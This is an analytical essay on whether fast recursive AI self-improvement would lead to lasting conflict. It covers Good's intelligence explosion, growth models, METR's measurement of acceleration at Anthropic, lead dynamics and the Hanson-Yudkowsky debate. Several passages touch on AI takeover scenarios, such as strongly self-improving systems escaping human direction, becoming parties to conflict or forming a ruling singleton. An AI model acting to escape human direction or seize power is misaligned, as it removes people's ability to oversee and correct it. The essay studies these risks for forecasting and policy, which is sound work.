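# Would rapid recursive self-improvement produce lasting conflict, and what can be forecast about its outcomes?

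## The question and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do that work better in turn. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly asking technical questions about whether such a loop could start, how fast it would run, and whether people could control the resulting systems. It also raises a political question, because if the loop runs fast, whoever leads may gain great power, and rivals who foresee this may fight to prevent it. Whether they would fight, and whether the conflict would outlast the burst of progress that caused it, depends on several separate claims. People who argue about these claims often mean different things by "self-improvement", "conflict" and "lasting".

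### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Instead of "ultraintelligent machine", later writers mostly use "superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields of thought.

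Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains through reproduction. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would not be worth the money, but thought that anyone able to build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice as much. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

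Good's argument is weakest where he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine might not set off an explosion, because the next improvement might be small or take longer to find than the last. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a chain of generations, each creating more intelligent machines. He thought the most promising way to resist it was to deny that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Much of the dispute about speed is still over whether that proportionality holds.

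Good wrote little about politics in his 1965 paper. He expected ultraintelligent machines to create social problems and thought they might also solve them, and he judged that their value to the world would be enormous, "although the sign is uncertain". He claimed that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes an autobiographical note of 1998 in which Good returned to the paper's opening line, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", and he gave international competition as the reason people could not stop the machines from taking over. Good had therefore come to see rivalry between states as part of the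 danger, but he feared a takeover by machines and did not predict a long war between the rivals.

### AI that helps and AI that designs its successor

In today's AI companies, the self-improvement loop runs through ordinary research work. Researchers choose a question, write code, train a model, test it and decide what to try next. When an AI system takes over some of these tasks, the work goes faster and yields a better model, which the company then uses for a larger share of the tasks. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat this as workforce growth, in which better AI systems amount to more and faster researchers, who produce still better AI systems. They focus on software because a company can use an improved system in its research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

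They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition specifies the pace of progress but not how much of the work humans still direct, and companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently on that point. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, describes how the company's own work has changed. Its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, then let AI agents edit whole files, and by mid-2026 had agents that ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a stage not yet reached, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Other companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the making of better models,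 according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune. By that looser definition, recursive self-improvement has gone on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the article that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

In November 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, proposed a clearer pair of terms in a personal capacity (Hyperdimensional, 2026). In **weak recursion**, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for laying more railway, and programmers write software with software. In **strong recursion**, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Ball knows of no historical case, and he does not count human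 beings as one because people pass on knowledge to their children but do not design their children's brains.

Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI, on a large and fast-growing scale, and almost none of the strong kind. His main evidence is a study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, 2026). The speed-up was on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers and managers mostly specified them. This is consistent with METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Ball has an interest in the matter, since his employer depends on using AI to improve AI and he argues against banning the practice. He also wants laws to keep humans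 in practical control of AI development, so his distinction is not simply a defence of the industry.

The boundary may not stay clear for long. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Humans supervise this work but do very little of it, and it could become strong recursion gradually rather than on any one day.

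Weak recursion may be enough to cause conflict. Ball expects that it could make AI capabilities rise faster over the coming year than they ever have, and a rival government will worry about that rise whether or not a human approved each step. Whether recursion is weak or strong matters more for who ends up holding power. Under weak recursion, the gains go to the people in a company or state who direct the systems, whereas under strong recursion the systems might escape human direction and could then become parties to a conflict themselves.

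### Conflict and its neighbours

Conflict here means a contest in which parties use resources or accept losses to harm, coerce or disable each other, with or without armies. Around 2010, a computer worm named Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, and it was an act of conflict although nobody declared war. A government that sabotaged a rival's data centres to stop a training run would also be engaging in conflict.

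In peaceful competition, each side tries to do better than the other, and any harm to the loser is a by-product. Two AI companies that undercut each other's prices, poach each other's researchers and rush out models are competing, even if they dislike each other. Espionage is a borderline case. A state that copies a rival's model to catch up is still mostly trying to improve its own position, but if it also corrupts the rival's copy, it has entered into conflict.

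Power can also change hands without a contest. In March 1938 Austria's chancellor, under threat of a German invasion, told the army not to resist. German troops marched in, and Germany took control without a fight. Something similar could happen if one state or company built AI so far ahead of its rivals' that they gave in.

Finally, a party can lose influence gradually, without a single moment of defeat. The dollar replaced sterling as the world's leading currency over decades, mostly through many separate decisions by traders, banks and governments. People could lose influence to AI systems in a similar way if officials and managers handed over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason. Chan and colleagues raise the related worry that automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

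Some of these outcomes could be worse than a war. An unresisted dictatorship, for example, might do more harm than a year of sabotage. Much of the literature on advanced AI concerns loss of control or seizure of power, but evidence that either is likely does not show that conflict is likely. It may even be evidence against conflict, since people who have lost the means to resist cannot keep fighting.

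### Three meanings of "lasting"

A conflict can last because the fighting continues, as it did between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988. It can also last because the fighting recurs. India and Pakistan first went to war over Kashmir in 1947 and have fought over it several times since, with long ceasefires in between. People sometimes also call a conflict lasting when only its result endures. For example, the United States fought Mexico for about two years in the 1840s and has held California ever since.

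In the argument examined here, lasting conflict means fighting that continues or recurs after the fast transition is over. A war that began and ended within the months of an intelligence explosion would not qualify, however destructive it was. **Lock-in**, by contrast, is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes very hard to reverse. A quick and total victory is the most effective way to produce lock-in, but it is also one of the least likely to produce lasting conflict, so anyone who infers lasting conflict from this kind of lock-in has supported the opposite conclusion.

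### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the case for expecting lasting conflict runs as follows.

1. **Fast loop.** Once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, progress accelerates sharply, so that years of advances arrive within months or less. The evidence comes under *How fast self-improvement could become, and what speed does to a lead*.
2. **Concentrated power.** Whoever is ahead when this happens can turn a technical lead into power that others cannot check, at the extreme a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. *Whether a technical lead would become concentrated power* takes this up.
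3. **Conflict.** The prospect of such concentration leads rivals to sabotage, coerce or attack. *Why a fast shift in power could bring states to war* deals with the theory, and *Conflicts over AI, with AI systems and between AI systems* with the forms it could take.
4. **Persistence.** The conflict continues or keeps recurring after the transition. This is the matter of *Whether such a conflict would last*.

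Chan and colleagues connect the first three. They write that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and that this prospect could give rivals a reason to take or threaten preemptive action. They also describe what might prevent this. Physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back the wider effects of even superhuman AI. The spread of AI capabilities to other actors could preserve checks on power, and gains in fields that favour the defender could make relations between states more stable. Showing that a conflict would last requires a separate argument.

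The conclusion requires all four premises, so doubts about each one compound. As an illustration, if each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This is not the total chance of lasting conflict, which could also arise in other ways, such as through slow AI progress between hostile powers.

The premises also interact, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can mislead. Rivals act on what they expect, so the third premise can come true even if the first two are false. A government might attack to prevent an intelligence explosion that was never going to happen. Forecasts from AI developers could encourage such an attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, as reported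 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Fear of falling behind also discourages restraint. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verified pause in frontier development, but concedes that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

The second and fourth premises are in tension. If the leader's advantage is decisive, the leader can end opposition soon after choosing to, so the conflict doesn't last. A long conflict requires an advantage large enough to frighten rivals into acting but small enough for them to survive the leader's response. Much of the argument depends on how wide that range is.

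All this treats conflict as a harmful effect of technological change. An older tradition in sociology, conflict theory, treats struggle between groups as a cause of social change, sometimes for the better. *Conflict as a cause of social change* discusses what that view adds, including the possibility that a contest over AI would shape the institutions that follow.

How much anyone can know about the outcome in advance is a separate question. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but right to expect large artificial neural networks that learn by reinforcement and handle language well. When he came to the later machines that other machines would design, he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard,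 gives a reason for the same modesty in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*. If each AI system in the chain also has the job of refining what counts as "better", descendants a few generations on could be quite unlike the system that people started with. *What can and cannot be known about the outcome in advance* covers which predictions can still be made despite this difficulty, and *How well AI progress and war have been forecast* covers the record of past forecasts.

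## How fast self-improvement could become, and what speed does to a lead

The first premise, a fast loop, depends on how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to make the next one, which is the point Chalmers questioned. Economists who study innovation already had an equation for this kind of relationship.

### The growth equation

Let A be a measure of an AI system's capability. In the simplest model of the self-improvement loop, A rises at a rate proportional to A itself raised to some power r:

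dA/dt = k · A^r

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r determines the shape of the curve. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year, however good the systems become. If r is between 0 and 1, better systems speed up the work, but each doubling of capability still takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach that point. The equation is still useful if it fits a large part of the growth before then.

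In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and that Chan and colleagues apply to AI, r depends on two opposing effects. More researchers produce more ideas, though not necessarily in proportion, and λ measures how output rises with their number. Ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and β measures this effect. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the efficiency of AI systems and E is the amount of research labour. When people do the research, E grows slowly. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many systems, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A makes the rate of progress proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and this exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

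Chan and colleagues define r as the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses r for the exponent. Both pass 1 at the same point. At the average values Chan and colleagues use (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), both are about 1.39, so the difference matters little here.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from 2025 work by Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and used the number of people publishing in each as a stand-in for research labour. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that slows down.

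Chan and colleagues turn these values into a timetable by starting from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With the average λ and β, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

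This calculation starts when AI systems have taken over all of the research, which has not happened yet. It also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when the automated workforce first arrives, which could be large. OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens when doing a research task that would take a person a full working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues estimate that this capacity could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

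The 17-month figure also depends on a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. In Jones's model, as Ord sets it out, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and β falls so that the ratio stays at 1.39, the same calculation gives about 23 months. If the true value of r is below 1, the loop never produces a tenfold speed-up.

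Chan and colleagues give reasons why r could be lower or higher than estimated. Computing power grew quickly over the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone. But r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements outside the main training run, such as later fine-tuning and better tools. They also treat a more capable system as a larger number of ordinary researchers, when one outstanding researcher might do what no number of mediocre ones could. Economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

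### What could hold the loop back

r already includes diminishing returns but not the other frictions that Chan and colleagues list, and the 17-month figure applies only if none of those frictions has an effect.

Computing power is the most serious constraint because it could rule out a software-driven explosion. Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train models. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Better algorithms would not solve this by themselves, since they make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow this way. Results from small tests may not hold for very large models, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success.

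Data constrains some fields more than others. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, since an agent can change some code and measure whether the result improves. Testing an idea in biology often requires a slow and expensive experiment, so an explosion in AI research need not bring equally fast progress in other fields.

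Tasks that AI cannot do could also limit how fast everything else moves. A theoretical paper by Davidson and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks in principle, but there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation. A frontier training run can also last three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far that can go.

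### Generation time

Slow steps matter more than the growth equation implies, because the equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain feeding back at once. In practice, a company trains a model, puts it to work, and benefits from its contributions only later. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however fast the steps grow. Growth can still be faster than exponential. With an r of 2, for example, capability becomes infinite at a finite date in the continuous equation, but rounds of fixed length produce double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

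Progress could become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each round shrank towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and run on those same computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the doublings also get shorter, and infinitely many would be complete after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues accept that this part of the model cannot be right, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

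Ord shows that the size of the gain in each round hardly matters for this result. If the rounds shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so even enormous gains do not produce a singularity. If they shrink very slightly faster, tiny gains are enough to produce one.

He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself (its "scaffold") in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system better at research, and the gains would soon run out. Designing better pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades.

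Ord therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually capability nears a ceiling and levels off. The ceiling might be a limit on intelligence itself, or it might come from limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, in which case progress could stop far short of the best possible system.

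This counts against unlimited progress by a fixed date, but much less against the first premise, which requires only years of advances within months. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. He also warns that measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth will explode.

### METR's study of Anthropic

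The best public measurement of a speed-up so far is the study mentioned above, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and released it on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's summary of its access, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

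The main measurement uses an index maintained by Anthropic that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's progress on the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR's staff are less certain than that interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

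METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as before, so if the estimate is right, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The research group Epoch AI has found an acceleration across the industry on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model like this can speed up progress without any self-improvement loop.

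Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff by about 1.55 times when the self-reported figure was 4. Anthropic also says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

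The 1.9-fold figure depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the figure could also be too low. For example, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

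Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Some critics found it contradictory for a company that campaigns for safety and a slowdown to accelerate AI development. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

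In August, Anthropic said in a risk report that it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR compared the public version of the report with a private one and with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL.

The study does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of computing power, but steady growth still contributes to progress every year. In an explosion driven by software alone, progress would have to keep accelerating without that growth. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

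### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and argues that Chalmers and other defenders have not supplied it. He also gives four reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow.

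One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. In the standard example, doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it did in the early 1970s. The growth equation already accounts for this through β, so progress depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. An automated workforce could grow very fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The dispute with Thorstad is therefore about whether r is above 1, and the estimates suggest that it is but don't settle the question.

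His argument from bottlenecks has held up better. A process can move only as fast as its slowest essential part, so great progress in most areas may achieve little if one essential part lags. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

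Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the energy that computers need. Nobody disputes that such limits exist, and Ord's phases end with one. The first premise depends on how far progress can go before it reaches them, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

His last argument is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in intelligence. In chess, for example, ratings have risen roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. The same progress looks exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, and there may be no fact about which scale is the natural one. METR's result has the same problem, because a steady rise on one index could be an accelerating rise on another.

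The newer evidence makes the claim less extraordinary than it was in 2024. METR's staff had thought that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, according to the summary that uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They now think it has happened. Yet this is a single doubling of pace, at one company, with people still directing the work. Thorstad can fairly reply that it is weak evidence about many further rounds of acceleration. His case against an ascent to intelligence orders of magnitude beyond ours remains strong, but his case against the more modest first premise is weaker, since a few more doublings of pace would make that premise true.

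### A three-month lead

Rivals care about the gap between them as well as the overall pace of progress. Suppose two developers follow the same curve, one three months ahead of the other. A gap of about this size is realistic, since Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four months.

Under exponential growth, a leader who stays a fixed time ahead of a follower keeps the same capability ratio. If capability doubles every 4.5 months, a leader three months ahead is always about 1.59 times as capable as the follower. The ratio grows if capability instead equals 1 divided by the time left before the asymptote, which is the curve that the growth equation gives when r is 2. When the follower has 12 months left, the leader has 9, and the ratio is 12/9, or about 1.33. When the follower has 4 months left, the leader has 1, and the ratio is 4.

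| Follower's time left | Leader's time left | Ratio if capability is 1/(time left) | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 | 1.59 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 | 1.59 |

The leader is three months ahead in every row. If r is 1.39, which is closer to the estimates above, the ratio rises from about 2.1 in the top row to about 35 in the bottom row, because the climb is then less concentrated in the last few days.

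Neither developer would reach the asymptote, because generation time has a minimum. But a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability even without an asymptote. If both developers' progress settled at ten times today's pace, capability would double about every two weeks. A three-month lead would then be worth almost seven doublings, making the leader about 100 times as capable by this measure. Ord argues more generally that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

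In Chan and colleagues' model, A measures software efficiency, so a ratio of 100 means the leader could run 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. That does not necessarily make the leader 100 times as powerful outside its data centres. The example assumes equal computing power and no copying. A follower that learned the leader's methods would catch up sooner, and one with fewer chips might never catch up.

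The advantage would also be temporary if both developers faced the same ceiling. The ratio would peak while the leader was still climbing, then shrink as its progress slowed, and the follower would reach the ceiling three months after the leader. Ord warns that different explosions need not end at the same level, so part of the gap could remain. If they did end at the same level, a leader that wanted a permanent advantage would have to use its superior systems during those months to stop the follower from catching up.

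## Whether a technical lead would become concentrated power

A developer whose AI systems are a hundred times as capable as its rival's would at first have an extraordinary capacity for research. To gain power over anyone, it would have to turn that research into weapons, wealth or obedience, which takes time, materials and the cooperation of people outside the data centre. The second premise is that the leader could do enough of this before others caught up or stepped in.

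### Decisive advantage and singletons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two standard terms in *Superintelligence* (2014). A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the whole world. A **singleton** is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that no rival can challenge. It could be any kind of government, including a world democracy, a global dictatorship or a ruling AI system.

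A singleton and a decisive advantage can each exist without the other. States could form a singleton by treaty even if none of them was far ahead, and a state with a decisive advantage could decline to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to take control of the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, so its advantage may not have been decisive, but it still had a large military lead and let it lapse.

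World domination is also a much higher bar than a rival's leaders would use. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers whether China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered". Either the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's great-power status would count. A country can lose that status without being invaded, as Britain did within a few decades of 1945.

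A lead in AI is different from all of these. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes AI's effects on a state's ability to deter and use force, on the resources behind its power, and on how well it understands and adapts to events. A country could have the best models and still be slow to benefit in any of these ways. In the United States, the best models belong to competing companies that have no armies, so an American lead over China does not yet belong to any one person or office.

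### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how an AI takeoff would go. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts. The two disagreed about how fast a takeoff would be, but their disagreement about who would advance matters more for the second premise. Yudkowsky thought that one project could get far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected many firms and countries to advance more or less together.

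*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He expected the resulting AI to be far more intelligent than anything else around, and to soon produce technologies that would have taken people decades to develop.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that help improve each other, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right idea, a skilled team and a head start of years, but he lost most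 of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be small when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they buy inputs from each other. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than some earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thought this explained much of why human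 brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AI systems would accumulate advantages faster than a team of people with good tools.

Events since then have favoured Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as being that AI would be a gradual affair like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, but very general AI systems arrived sooner than he expected. Hanson was closer on the shape of the industry. Progress has depended on enormous computing power and capital, and the leaders are large companies that sell their systems to the world, whereas Yudkowsky had thought a small group more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky was also surprised by how far capabilities rose before AI did much of the research. The main dispute remains unsettled, because Yudkowsky expected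 the local jump to come once AI was good enough at AI research, and companies are only now reaching that stage.

So far the leading companies are close together. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155 in May 2026, with overlapping margins of error. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag by four months, or 8 points on the same index, so the 4-point gap between OpenAI and Meta corresponds to about two months.

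The true gaps may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Some of the difference may arise because testers run open models on outside services, which can degrade performance. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities, which have more direct military uses, at six to seven months. All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test, whereas METR's study of Anthropic depended heavily on models that were unavailable for outside testing.

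Even a gap of eight months fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. To tell which is right, we would need to know whether the gaps widen as AI takes over more of the research, but the published figures use too many different measures to show a trend.

### Diffusion and espionage

The gaps are short because methods spread. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, companies release their models, and spies steal unreleased work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some writers think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might even be content as a "fast follower", letting American companies make discoveries and then exploiting them.

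This check could weaken when it mattered most. Much of today's diffusion is voluntary, and a company or government that believed an intelligence explosion had begun could stop releasing models, restrict publication and guard its staff. Copying also takes time, and if progress were ten times as fast as now, a lag of a few months could span a large part of the rise in capability.

Stealing a model also would not give a state the leader's chips. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, expects computing hardware to remain a key difference between competitors even as AI improves. A state that stole the leader's best model but had a tenth as many chips could run only a tenth as many copies, so its research would fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

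Yet chips also limit the leader. Most advanced AI hardware depends on a supply chain that includes Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. This is the mutual dependence on Hanson's list. The suppliers share in the leader's gains, but they could refuse to deliver if they or their governments became alarmed. A refusal would do little to stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because the leader would already own the chips it needed, but it would slow anything that required new hardware.

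### From research to weapons

Suppose the leader keeps its methods secret and uses its AI systems to design a new weapon. Engineers still have to build and test it, factories have to manufacture it in quantity, and soldiers have to learn to use it. AI speeds up the design work more than these later steps.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, emphasises this delay in his chapter for Perry World House. He points out that even a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work still requires factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and who each know things the others don't. He infers that the largest military gains may go to whichever state best reorganises its defence industry, which he thinks has more to do with politics and administration than with AI. Mueller likewise assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a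 few years to integrate human-level AI.

The usual reply is that abundant research labour would shorten the later steps too. AI systems could replace some physical trials with simulation, pick out the most informative experiments, and direct the people who do the building. Slow fields would not hold back fast ones, and an army needs breakthroughs in only a few fields. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that a century of technological progress within a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down.

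If technology advanced ten times as fast as today, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. That is a serious advantage in design but a modest one in forces ready to fight. The United States chose the builder of the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. To turn a lead of this size into a decisive advantage in physical weapons, the leader would have to speed up manufacturing and training almost as much as research.

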